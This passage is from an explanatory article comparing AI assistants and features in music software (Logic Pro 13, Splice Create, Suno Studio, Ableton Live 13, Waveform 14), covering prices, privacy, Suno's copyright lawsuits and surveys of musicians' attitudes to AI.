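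Voorhees, in *A Closer Look at Apple’s Upcoming Creator Studio Update*, was much more positive. He tested the beta for a week before its release and named the assistant as one of his favourite features. Logic is complex enough that newcomers often don't know what to do next, and he liked that he could ask a question and get an answer specific to Logic. He had wanted this so much that he built his own version the year before, using the AI coding tools Codex and Claude Code to search Apple's support pages for Logic.

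Voorhees uses Logic to edit podcasts and edited four episodes with the new version. He needs only a small part of the program for that, and said his editing had hardly changed. His review is good evidence that the assistant helps people find their way around the program, but he didn't test whether it can fix a muddy mix or edit a bass part. Kirn, a music technology writer, judges the feature as a whole.

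The two reviews are therefore compatible, because Apple's assistant could be a good replacement for the manual and still be disappointing at audio engineering. Answering questions about a program with thorough documentation is the easier task, and Fender's Studio Assistant also did it well.

### Price and requirements

The assistant requires a subscription to Apple Creator Studio, which costs $12.99 a month or $129 a year, according to MacRumors' *Paid $200 for Logic Pro?* (2026). The subscription also includes the video editor Final Cut Pro, the image editor Pixelmator Pro and several other programs. Apple still sells Logic on its own for a one-time payment of $199.99, but those buyers don't get the assistant.

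This disappointed some existing owners, iTouch.hu reported, because the October announcement hadn't mentioned the restriction. According to *«Creator Studio»-Updates* (Rechsteiner, 2026), only the assistant remains exclusive to subscribers. Existing owners still received the other changes, including the new design, the iPad support and an improved Stem Splitter. The Stem Splitter can now separate a recorded drum part into kick, snare, hi-hat and so on, so a musician could turn down the snare in a loop she has only as a single file.

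For someone who uses only Logic, a subscription costs less at first than buying the program. With yearly billing, the total reaches $258 at the start of the second year, $58 more than the one-time price. With monthly billing, it passes the one-time price of $199.99 in the sixteenth month. The prices MacRumors gives include no discount for people who already own Logic, so an owner who wants the assistant but has no use for the other programs would pay $129 a year for the assistant alone.

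Some people can pay much less. MusicRadar's *Artists don’t want this type of technology to replace their creativity* listed a price of $2.99 a month or $30 a year for university students and educators when the bundle launched in January 2026. A standard subscriber can share the bundle with up to five family members, so a family of six can pay $21.50 each per year. People who buy a new Mac or iPad get the bundle free for three months.

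The assistant has stricter requirements than Logic itself. According to Apple, Logic Pro 13 needs macOS 26.1 and a Mac with Apple silicon, the processors Apple has used in place of Intel's since 2020. The assistant needs macOS 27 and works only in US English for now.

Apple says subscribers who cancel keep their project files and can open them again if they resubscribe or buy Logic outright. With the one-time purchase, the musician could continue her song without a monthly fee, but she would have to finish it without the assistant.

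### Usage limits and privacy

Kirn notes that subscribers' use of the assistant is limited, and Voorhees found a menu with usage statistics and a note about monthly use. Neither the announcement nor the coverage of the release seems to give a number of requests, so it is hard to say whether an ordinary evening of work would come close to the limit.

Apple has a page on usage limits for Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features across its products. Apple plans to make a feature temporarily unavailable once someone reaches the limit, and to sell increased access. The limits may vary with how complex the request is and how busy Apple's systems are. The page doesn't mention Logic, and Kirn points out that Logic's documentation never uses the term "Apple Intelligence", but Apple's usage terms cover "intelligent features across apps", which sounds broad enough to include the assistant.

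If the same rules apply, a musician could lose the assistant halfway through a mix. She would still have every fader and menu, but losing the assistant would be worse for her if she had never learned to use them.

Patrick wrote in October that Apple hadn't clarified how much of the processing happens on the Mac and how much on remote servers, which matters for privacy. At least some requests probably go to a server, since Apple would have little reason to set a limit if the customer's own computer did all the work.

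A producer working on an unreleased album should therefore be as cautious with the assistant as with Splice's Rheo until Apple explains what data leaves the computer. The Browser's automatic tagging is safer in this respect, since Apple has said the analysis runs on the device.

### Compared with Splice Create

The two programs have more in common than their reputations suggest. The table compares them on the known points, using Synthtopia's report for Splice Create.

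| | Logic Pro 13 | Splice Create beta |
|---|---|---|
| How the user gives requests | Typing in a chat window | Speaking or typing |
| What the assistant can do | Some tasks with tracks, mixing, regions and editing | Find sounds, group drums, apply effects, handle repetitive work |
| Help with learning | Answers to questions | Advice from Rheo and Point Mode's step-by-step tutorials |
| Sounds | Apple's library, a Splice library and the user's own files | Splice's catalogue and instruments |
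| Price | $12.99 a month or $129 a year with the assistant; $199.99 once without it | Create Pro at an introductory $9.99 a month; free level unclear |

The clearest difference is that Rheo accepts spoken requests, though this difference is smaller than it looks. Macs can turn speech into text in most places where the user can type, so a Logic user could probably dictate a request into the chat window, check it for misheard words, and press a key to send it. Rheo's voice control is more useful than dictation if it works from across the room while the user is holding a guitar.

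Splice Create may be better for a complete beginner because of Point Mode. A chat window helps people who can put their problem into words, but someone who has never heard of compression won't ask about it. A tutorial can introduce it at the right moment. Logic's assistant can explain compression once a beginner has come across the word, and Voorhees's experience suggests that it explains such things well.

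Logic already has Session Players, software accompanists that create new parts such as bass or keyboards. They used to need the user to supply the chords, but the previous version of Logic added Chord ID, which identifies the chords in an existing recording. MusicRadar found that Chord ID was quick and usually effective, and that users could correct its occasional mistakes on complex chords.

If the musician drags her guitar loop to Logic's Chord Track, Chord ID identifies the chords and when they change. A Session Player can then generate a bassline that changes with them, which matching tempo and key alone can't ensure. Splice Create can also generate basslines, but Synthtopia doesn't report whether it can follow a recording's chords this closely.

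Twelve months of Create Pro would cost $119.88 if the introductory price lasted, about nine dollars less than a year of Apple's bundle. Apple's bundle includes a complete professional DAW, but a beginner may be able to start with Splice for free.

### Apple's case for the assistant

Apple told MusicRadar in January that musicians want AI to help when they need it, without replacing their creativity. Brent Chiu-Watson, who markets Apple's apps, went further in October, saying the new assistants would "change the game" for how people use and learn the company's programs. Voorhees's review gives some support to the claim about learning, but Kirn's doesn't suggest that the assistants have made such a large difference yet.

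The more modest and stronger argument is that Apple added the assistant to a program that works without it, and anyone who finds it unhelpful can close the chat window. Kirn didn't consider version 13 a major departure from earlier releases, and much of the update consists of fixes to older features. He counts the undo history, which Logic now keeps by default, among the most important small changes, and it should be useful to anyone who lets software edit their song.

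People who don't want a chatbot in their DAW can buy Logic without the assistant, and for them the one-time purchase is the better product, though MacRumors presented the restriction as bad news for those who had paid $200. The one-time purchase still includes other AI features, such as the Stem Splitter. MusicRadar expected the emphasis on AI and Session Players in the previous version of Logic to make some experienced producers uneasy, but recommended the program anyway.

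Subscribers have less choice, because their fee includes the assistant even if they don't use it. Apple's developers also have limited time, and working on a chat window leaves them less for the touch controls that Kirn liked so much.

Splice is taking a greater risk with Rheo than Apple is with its assistant. If Apple's assistant never improves, Logic will still have its instruments, editing tools and existing users. Splice Create isn't established in this way, and on the Mac it has to compete with Logic for people who want Splice's sounds and an assistant in the same program.

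## Suno Studio: production software built around a song generator

Suno, an American company, began with a song generator that turned a typed description into a finished recording with vocals. On 25 September 2025 it launched Suno Studio, a DAW that runs in a web browser and lets users arrange and edit the parts of a song on a multitrack timeline. Splice, by contrast, had started with single sounds and worked towards whole songs.

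Suno saved time by buying WavTool, a DAW that also ran in a browser, in June 2025. Studio uses WavTool's technology, according to Wieduwilt, who writes the blog AI Musicpreneur. In its launch post, Suno (2025) complained that in traditional DAWs "you can only work with what already exists". The complaint applies only to working with samples, since people record and write new music in ordinary DAWs every day.

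Studio users can split a song they have generated into stems, which appear on separate, synchronized tracks. They can then delete the drums, move the chorus or generate a new version of one part. They can also start from their own recording and generate parts to go with it. TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation* describes the original version as great for touching up songs, but says the reviewer wouldn't have chosen it for composing them.

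### What Studio does now and what it costs

The original version lacked several features that most DAWs have had for decades. Studio 2.0, announced on 13 August in *Introducing Studio 2.0* (Phipps, 2026), added MIDI editing, a synthesizer, effects such as compression and reverb, and automation. It also has a chat bar, still in beta, that can generate parts, arrange the song, change the mix and answer questions about the project.

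The chat bar can build new effects. If a user asks for tape saturation (the mild distortion of an old tape recorder) with a wobble, Studio makes a working plug-in, and the user can then ask for a slower wobble. Synthtopia lists nothing like this for Splice Create. But Studio can't load VST or Audio Units plug-ins, so musicians who own some must export their tracks and use them elsewhere.

According to Suno's help page, users can export the whole song, a selected range or every track separately. The page lists only audio formats, although the 2025 version of Studio could also export MIDI. Studio needs a computer or tablet with at least 4GB of memory, and Suno recommends the Chrome browser. Windows users can therefore run it now, but Splice Create is not yet available to them.

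Studio comes only with Suno's Premier plan, which costs $24 to $30 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support, an AI chat bar*. Even the lower price is more than twice the introductory $9.99 for Create Pro. Since 3 September 2026, Suno has limited song downloads to seven in total for free users, 20 a month for Pro subscribers and 60 a month for Premier. The company said this would make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. Exports from Studio have no limit, so Premier subscribers can still export in bulk.

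Google has a similar product, Flow Music, which gained AI song editing and stem splitting in July (Mirchandani, 2026, *Google Flow Music Spaces is becoming an all-in-one AI music studio*).

### One request in two programs

Suppose the musician with the two-minute song has only her four-bar drum loop so far and asks for "a bassline for this drum loop". The drums have no key and her request doesn't specify one, so the bassline she accepts will set the key for the guitar and the vocal. In either program, she would do better to name a key.

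In Splice Create, she can search for a loop that suits the drums and get a recording of somebody playing a bass, or she can have the program write a bassline in MIDI and choose an instrument to play it.

In Suno Studio, she types the request into the chat bar and the model generates a new bassline to go with the drums. It may sound as if somebody played it, though nobody did. The model makes two clips each time, and she listens to both, keeps one and places it on the timeline.

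| | Retrieved loop | Composed MIDI | Generated audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she gets | A person's recording | Notes for an instrument to play | A new recording that nobody played |
| Changing one note | Difficult | Easy | Difficult, unless she converts it to MIDI |
| Making the same request again | May find the same loop | May give different notes | Gives different audio |
| Who made it | Usually a known maker | No single source | No single source |

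**Editing.** The bassline has sixteen notes, one per beat. MIDI stores about four numbers for each (pitch, start, length and force), or 64 in all. Eight seconds of stereo audio at 48,000 measurements per second per channel takes 768,000 numbers, and none of them stands for a note. If the third note is wrong, she can drag it to the right pitch in MIDI, but in the audio she has to cut it out and shift its pitch, or replace the clip.

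She can get around this by dragging the clip onto a MIDI track, which converts it to notes, then correcting the wrong one and playing the part on Studio's synthesizer. If she wants a more realistic bass, the model can generate an audio "cover" of her corrected notes, though this may change other details. The chat bar can also write a MIDI clip from scratch. Studio therefore relies less on finished audio than its origins suggest. Splice's program has similarly become less dependent on human recordings by adding Variations.

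Suno also warns that new clips sometimes land slightly ahead of or behind the beat, and advises users to check them against the metronome. At 120 beats per minute, a sixteenth of a bar lasts 125 milliseconds, so a bass note that is 30 milliseconds late is off by about a quarter of that length. Moving the whole clip can fix a constant delay, but not one that varies from note to note.

Suno can generate a different clip each time it is given the same request, though a saved clip stays the same, just as downloaded loops and saved MIDI notes do. When GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, gathered evidence against Suno, it entered identical prompts between four and 176 times, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Repeating the prompts would have had little point if Suno returned the same audio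 each time.

Suno also replaces its models, and in September 2026 it announced that it would retire all the old ones. A musician who returns to a song next year for four more bars of the same bass may therefore have to generate them with a different model. It would be safer for her to export every clip she likes.

Splice knows who supplied each of its loops, but a generated clip has no single source. The record companies needed considerable effort just to find out which recordings Suno was trained on. They searched the training data with Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by their sound, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. The search could show that Suno had a copy of a particular song, but not how much that song contributed to a generated bassline.

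### The lawsuits over training data

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno in June 2024 over 560 recordings. In its reply that August, Suno said its training data included essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, or tens of millions of recordings, according to 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on ‘Essentially All Music’*. Suno didn't name its sources.

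In a court filing of 1 September 2026, Suno admitted that it had obtained audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. Hacked source code had already suggested this. 404 Media's *Hack reveals Suno AI music generator scraped YouTube, Deezer and Genius* describes instructions for collecting songs that appear to date from 2023 and 2024.

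Suno denies that any of this was illegal, mainly on the grounds of fair use, the rule in US law that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. Suno argues that it copied the recordings as part of a technical process the public never hears, in order to create a new, non-infringing product. It also accuses the record companies of using copyright to extend a monopoly.

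The record companies don't appear to claim in this case that Suno's songs copy theirs, as Suno notes in its filing. Their argument about harm rests partly on market dilution, the idea that large amounts of generated music can damage the market for existing recordings even if no generated song copies one. They cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. Upload counts are weak evidence of lost income, though, because many tracks have hardly any listeners.

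The YouTube admission matters for a separate claim that Suno broke a US law against bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The companies say Suno defeated YouTube's "rolling cipher", which is meant to prevent downloads. Suno's lawyers called this claim a "gambit" to get around fair use. They argue that the law covers controls on access but not controls on copying, and that anyone can already listen to the songs on YouTube. In August, Judge F. Dennis Saylor let the companies add the claim without deciding who is right.

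The judge refused to let Universal and Sony add 61,026 more recordings to the case and suggested they file a separate one. They did so on 18 September, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

US law allows damages for each work, so the total depends on the number of recordings. The companies want up to $150,000 per recording in the first case, or $84 million for all 560. The same rate would come to about $9 billion in the second case, well above Suno's $5.4 billion valuation in June. Suno says any infringement was innocent, which could reduce damages to $200 per work, or $112,000 in the first case and about $12 million in the second.

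### The German ruling

On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled in GEMA's favour against Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA had entered each song's title and lyrics into Suno with an instruction about style, and some of the results contained recognisable parts of the originals.

Suno said its models contain only mathematical patterns and blamed the resemblance on GEMA's narrow prompts. The court answered that the prompts hadn't specified any melody, harmony or rhythm, so the models must have stored them. It considered this storage to be copying that Germany's data mining exception doesn't cover.

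Morrison Foerster expects GEMA's repeated attempts to be important on appeal. At a hypothetical rate of one recognisable copy per hundred attempts, 176 attempts would produce at least one copy about 83 per cent of the time. Repeating a prompt can't supply a melody that the model never learned, so even a rare match supports the court's conclusion that the model contained the song. Suno could still fairly say that an ordinary user would rarely see such a copy.

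The Munich judges also rejected fair use under American law, but their reasoning depended heavily on the recognisable copies. The American record companies aren't relying on such copies, so Judge Saylor could reach a different result without disagreeing about the facts.

### The model made with Warner, BMG and Believe

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one from licensed music, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). The music company BMG signed a licence in August 2026, and the distributor Believe followed on 8 September, only five months after it had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno.

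Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, presented v6, a family of three models, on 9 September in *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026). The main model is designed for precise, polished results, v6-wild is less predictable, and v6-mini is free. Users can ask v6 to change a single word of a lyric, or to have a gospel choir sing the chorus, without changing the rest of the song. Shulman gives no example of correcting a single bass note.

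Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company built its v6 model from scratch and trained it on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Suno is now adding music from BMG and participating Believe artists. Brody also said v6 uses "technical and preference learnings" from the earlier models.

Universal and Sony argue that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). User data is one possible route. If it includes songs that people made with Suno's old models, v6 has learned from the output of models trained on YouTube recordings. Suno would need to publish much more about the data to settle the point.

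It is also unclear how much the musicians will earn. Yildirim's *AI Song Generator Suno Releases New Model Developed With Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno pays record companies and publishers, who then decide how to divide the money among artists and songwriters. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* adds that neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed what individuals will get.

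Suno's annual revenue had passed $300 million by February. If it paid out a tenth of that and the companies divided the money equally among a million recordings, each recording would earn $30 a year, shared by everyone who wrote it and played on it. The share and the number of recordings are invented, but dividing a pool across a large catalogue can easily produce amounts this small.

Session players may get nothing from such deals. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*.

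### Where the cases stood in late 2026

Several newer lawsuits concern musicians' identities. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reported that the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and others filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts. The owners of Elvis Presley's rights sued in California on 6 November with nearly 50 recorded examples, according to Henderson's *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (2026). They rely partly on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation. The owners of Eminem's music filed a similar suit, covered in Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

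Suno's output is the central issue here, unlike in the record companies' case. Suno says it blocks prompts that name artists or songs and screens the lyrics and audio that users upload.

The dates for the record companies' cases come from PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The entry on the two music publishers draws on PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026). The information about a possible appeal in Germany comes from Interspace Music's *German Court Rules Against Suno in GEMA AI Copyright Case*.

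| Who sued Suno | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 |
| Universal and Sony, first case | No ruling on fair use; motions that could decide the case are due by 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony, second case | Suno asked on 30 October to pause it until the fair use ruling |
| GEMA (Germany) | GEMA won in July; the ruling isn't final, and Suno was considering an appeal |
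| Koda (Denmark) | Still open in August |
| Round Hill and Gerencia 360 | Both open; since 19 October Suno has been the only defendant |
| Isbell and other musicians | Filed around the start of September; Suno says the claims have no merit |
| Presley's and Eminem's rights holders | Both newly filed in November |

A US ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. Until then, Studio's users cannot know whether the older models behind some of their songs were legal.

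### Who gets to make music

Shulman says Suno exists because more people should be able to enjoy making music. Someone who can't play an instrument, sing or pay for a studio can now turn her own words into a song in a few minutes. The company says more than 100 million people have used Suno. In a September court filing, it admitted only that over 12 million had generated music files, but the figures may come from different dates, and the larger one may include people who only listened.

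Even Suno's own staff have doubts about whether typing a description counts as making music. Phipps, who manages Studio, wrote that prompts are good for inspiration but "no substitute" for playing a part on a keyboard or recording an instrument. He thinks musicians put themselves into their work through hundreds of small choices, and a one-line prompt leaves most of those choices to the model.

Musicians' organisations reply that Suno used other people's work to open music-making to the public. In GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, chief executive Tobias Holzmüller says that AI "is nothing without humans" and that companies must pay for licences instead of taking music without permission. Other musicians fear for their jobs, and licences wouldn't remove that fear.

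A company can, at least in principle, offer a song generator for free and still pay musicians. Suno gives v6-mini away while paying for some of the music behind the v6 models, so it can hardly argue that the public would lose its song generator if it had to pay musicians. It is much harder to know how well v6 would work without anything learned from the older models.

Some musicians want the tools anyway. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he turns rough ideas into demos with Suno and finishes the songs with his producers. He also lets fans remix his music on the site and thinks this could become a good source of income if somebody finds a way to charge for it.

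## Ableton Live 13 and producers who want no AI assistant

Ableton opened the public beta of Live 13 on 10 November 2026, three days after Synthtopia reported on Splice Create. In *Ableton Live 13 hands-on*, Kirn (2026) was pleased that the new version came with "no mention of AI" and enjoyed talking about music-making tools again. Ableton plans to release the finished program in early 2027 (Vermeer, 2026, *Ableton Announces Live 13 With Step Sequencer, ARA 2 and No AI*). People who buy Live 12 before then get the upgrade free.

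### What Live 13 offers instead

The main addition in Live 13 is a step sequencer, a grid on which the user switches notes on and off. FL Studio and Logic have similar ones. In Live's version, each row can have its own length, speed, direction and swing, with up to 128 steps.

Suppose the musician with the two-minute song keeps her kick and snare at 16 steps, or one bar, but gives the hi-hat 15 steps and a shaker 14. The rows start together and line up again only after 1,680 steps, the smallest number divisible by 16, 15 and 14. That is 105 bars, or three and a half minutes at 120 beats per minute, so the full pattern never repeats during her song. She can also give a single step a chance of playing, such as 50 per cent. Both methods give her plenty of variation without a model trained on other people's drum patterns, though she still has to judge whether the result sounds good.

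Two other additions help with jobs that Image-Line's Gopher couldn't do in The Verge's test. With Capture Automation, a user can turn knobs and move faders without recording, then press Capture to turn those movements into editable automation, according to Synthtopia's *Ableton Announces Live 13, Adding Step Sequencing, ARA 2 Support* (2026). Our musician could make her fade-out by pulling down a fader while she listens. The second addition is a browser that opens beside the instrument or effect in use and previews presets in context, as an Ableton certified trainer showed in Sonicstate's *Ableton Live 13 Beta* (2026). She still has to choose the preset herself, but it should take less time.

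Ableton's *What's new in Live 13* also lists Looplet, which plays up to four parts of one sample at once, and a drum synthesizer with more than 20 sound engines.

Live 13 also supports ARA 2, a standard that gives a plug-in access to a whole recording, not just the sound passing through it at that moment. Suite, the most expensive edition of Live, comes with Melodyne Essential, an ARA plug-in that can correct the tuning and timing of a vocal. Kirn has used ARA with Synthesizer V Studio, which sings with the help of machine learning. Live 13 will therefore let users work more closely with at least one AI plug-in than earlier versions did.

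### How much AI Live already has

Vermeer treats the lack of AI features as deliberate on Ableton's part. It may well be, but Ableton does not appear to have explained their absence, and it has not avoided AI in general.

Live 12 could already use a neural network to find similar sounds. Sound On Sound found that the results ranged from "spookily similar" to only roughly alike. Version 12.3 added Splice's library and, only in the Suite edition, stem separation. *Stem Separation*, a chapter of Ableton's Live manual, explains that the feature uses a deep learning model that runs on the user's computer without an internet connection.

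Ableton also has a head of AI research and development, Lillia Betz. In June 2026 she spoke to MusicRadar about Extensions, add-ons that can read and edit a Live project. People who can't program had begun using AI tools such as Claude Code to write software, and they could now write Extensions this way. According to MusicRadar's *After seeing them in action, I'm convinced*, Betz called the timing "a total coincidence" and said Ableton wasn't telling people to do this but was happy for them to, which is quite far from a policy against AI.

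Schmahl reports in *Ableton and AI?* that Ableton has also advertised for a senior machine learning research engineer. He guesses that any resulting features will work in the background. Ableton added stem separation in an update to Live 12, so it could add more AI to Live 13 after its release.

Live doesn't have a built-in assistant that chats with the user or edits the project on request. Other developers are already making assistants for it, including Melosurf and Feater. In the forum post *AI assistant/copilot for ableton live*, their makers promise that users can control Live in ordinary language. Users have to add these assistants themselves, so producers who don't want one never have to see it.

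### Waveform 14 and the user who left

Tracktion made the opposite choice with Waveform 14, which went into public beta in April 2026 and came out in June. *Waveform 14 Public Beta*, Tracktion's thread on the music software forum KVR, described an AI assistant in the program's side panel that would "assist you with your music making, not do it for you".

The assistant can answer questions from the manual, advise on a muddy vocal and write small scripts, for example to rename every clip after its track. It can also do a fair amount of the music making, by generating four bars of melody, bass and chords or by writing a bassline and drums to fit an existing melody. Users connect their own OpenAI or Anthropic account and pay for what they use, so Tracktion doesn't charge a subscription.

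One forum user installed the beta and quickly uninstalled it. The user first complained about the assistant, saying they would never be interested in AI features, could find no way to hide or disable them, and resented the wasted space in the panel. "For me, this makes the update an immediate non-starter", the user wrote. The user also called a panel that wouldn't dock at the bottom of the screen a "non-starter", and criticised the borders, the plug-in list and the renaming of old projects, so an off switch for the assistant might not have been enough to keep this user.

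Others in the thread disagreed. A second user gave up at Tracktion's description of the assistant, then said they were partly joking. A third, who also claimed to be old, called it "the best feature by far, if it works", because writing a script by trial and error could take hours. A handful of posts can't show how common these views are.

It was unclear whether the AI assistant in the Waveform 14 beta worked. In the KVR thread *Waveform 14 AI assistant tips?*, a user who had put $10 into an OpenAI account asked for a funky bassline and got a block of raw note data. The first four notes were C, E, C and G, evenly spaced, which is not very funky. Tracktion may have fixed the problem since.

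### Reasons to refuse an assistant

One objection to the assistant is that it takes up screen space even for people who never use it. If a panel takes up a fifth of a laptop screen, a producer who could see ten bars of her song now sees eight. In *Fender Studio Pro 8 Released* (2026), another KVR thread, a user with a similar complaint wanted to delete the Studio Assistant button but couldn't find an option for it.

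Losing skills matters more. In some of the experiments on students and programmers, people who relied on AI learned less, and an experienced producer may reasonably worry about getting out of practice. She could choose not to ask for help, but a chat window that is always open is tempting when she is stuck on a mix, and she would otherwise learn something by fixing it herself.

Some producers object to an AI assistant because they want the work to be theirs, and an assistant that picks the reverb or writes the bass makes some of the small decisions for them. Using AI may also get their music rejected. A reader commenting on Schmahl's article said their demo was rejected automatically after they ticked a box to say it used AI, although AI had supplied only a couple of extra drum patterns. Nobody has confirmed the story, but producers who expect to face such forms have a good reason to want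 software without an AI assistant, so they can be sure of their answer.

Privacy is a reason to refuse some AI tools but not others. To write a bassline for an unreleased melody, Waveform's assistant presumably has to send the melody's notes to OpenAI or Anthropic. A producer who cares only about privacy could refuse to use the assistant that way and still use Live's stem separation.

The objection about energy is hard to judge because no DAW maker seems to have published energy figures for its assistant. A single request probably uses little. An assistant that sends a description of the whole project with every request will use more than one that answers short questions, and training the model also uses energy.

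The last objection is that generated parts take work from other musicians, some of whom may have helped train the model without being paid. Sample libraries and drum machines also replaced some paid work, as defenders can point out, but the people who make samples are paid for them.

An off switch would restore the screen space and, if it works properly, keep the project private. It wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to how the company trained the model or to its effect on session players, because her money would still help pay for it. Another user in the Waveform thread made a milder version of this point: he or she liked the update but wished the developers had improved something other than AI.

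### What musicians tell surveys

Two surveys from late 2025 distinguish technical help from generated music. Tracklib, a company that licenses samples, summarises its survey in *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025). Moises, an AI music company, and Water & Music, a research group, report theirs in *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026).

| | Tracklib | Moises and Water & Music |
|---|---|---|
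| Who answered | 1,734 producers | 1,525 musicians, about 80% of them recruited through Moises |
| Question about use | "Do you currently use AI in your music production?" | Whether they had used AI for music-related work in the past 12 months |
| Answered yes | 32% | 67% |
| Technical help | 57% favour uses such as stem splitting and mastering | 71% of AI users had used stem separation |
| Whole songs from text | 82% are against | 24% of AI users had generated one |

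The difference in overall use comes partly from the questions, since "music-related work" in a whole year covers more than current use in production, and partly from who answered. Moises is best known for a stem separation app, which helps explain why people on its mailing list separate stems. Moises says in its report that the sample doesn't represent every musician. Tracklib sells access to human-made recordings and would benefit if producers rejected AI. In a third survey, LANDR (2025), which sells automated mastering, found that 87 per cent of 1,241 people from its community used AI somewhere in their work.

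None of these percentages is a safe estimate for musicians in general, but the pattern is more reliable because companies with different interests found it in different groups. Even in Moises's sample, only about 16 per cent of all respondents, including those who don't use AI, had generated a full song.

Even among AI users in the same survey, 58 per cent were concerned about authenticity and 37 per cent about lost jobs. Among people who earn money from music, 26 per cent thought AI had raised their income and fewer than 4 per cent thought it had lowered it. The survey may underrepresent session players who had lost most of their work to AI, since they might be less likely to be on a Moises mailing list.

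None of the published questions is about an assistant that edits a project on request. The closest evidence is a survey of almost 1,200 music creators for Sound On Sound and the audio company Sonarworks, which Inglis describes in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*. Nearly three-fifths saw potential for AI to speed up tedious jobs such as vocal tuning, drum editing and file management. More than a third worried that relying on AI would compromise their creative intent or make their work less individual, and only a fifth felt positive about AI overall. Based on these results, producers might welcome Rheo for grouping drum tracks but be much less enthusiastic about Splice Create's melody generator.

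Scepticism also does not always come from a lack of understanding. *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences*, a 2026 survey of sound designers, found that 80 per cent claimed at least a partial understanding of generative and procedural audio. Respondents preferred tools with detailed controls to fully automatic generation. They may overrate their understanding, but their preference is reasonable for people whose job is to get a particular sound.

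### Who would lose out without one

The best argument for including an assistant is that experienced producers aren't the only users. A beginner doesn't know the name of the effect she needs, so a manual doesn't help her much. *MixAssist*, a 2025 paper on AI help with mixing, reports that the producers interviewed mostly wanted AI as a teacher or technical assistant. One imagined it pointing out that a part needs a compressor and then showing how to set one up. Ableton has free online lessons for beginners, but they aren't tailored to each user's project.

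Disabled musicians could gain more from an assistant. Someone with limited use of her hands may find it slow or painful to drag small controls with a mouse. The Voice Control feature on Macs already lets her click buttons and menus by speech, but only one step at a time, while an assistant can carry out several steps from a single request. A blind musician could ask which tracks are muted instead of searching for each button with a screen reader. Wrong answers would also be harder for her to catch, because she can't glance at the mixer. Nobody appears to have published a test of Rheo with disabled users, so these benefits are plausible but unproven.

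All of this is possible with an assistant that people can remove. One of Schmahl's readers had no objection to AI in Live "as long as we can turn it off". That option would give beginners their help and inconvenience everyone else very little.

### Can users switch Rheo off?

Synthtopia's report on Splice Create doesn't mention a way to disable Rheo, and Splice does not appear to have published one. Users can presumably ignore Rheo and work by hand, since the program is a full DAW. It is unknown whether they can hide it or stop it from reading the project.

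Rheo also takes spoken commands. macOS lets users deny a program access to the microphone, but the setting applies to the whole program. If the musician denies access to block Rheo's voice commands, she probably can't record her vocal in Splice Create either. She would need a separate switch for voice commands inside the program, and should look for one in the settings before she starts.

Even if Rheo could be turned off completely, the stem separation, sample variations and MIDI generators might remain. A producer who objects only to chatbot interruptions could accept that, but one who wants no AI in her music would have to avoid those tools herself, as she would already have to avoid stem separation in Live.
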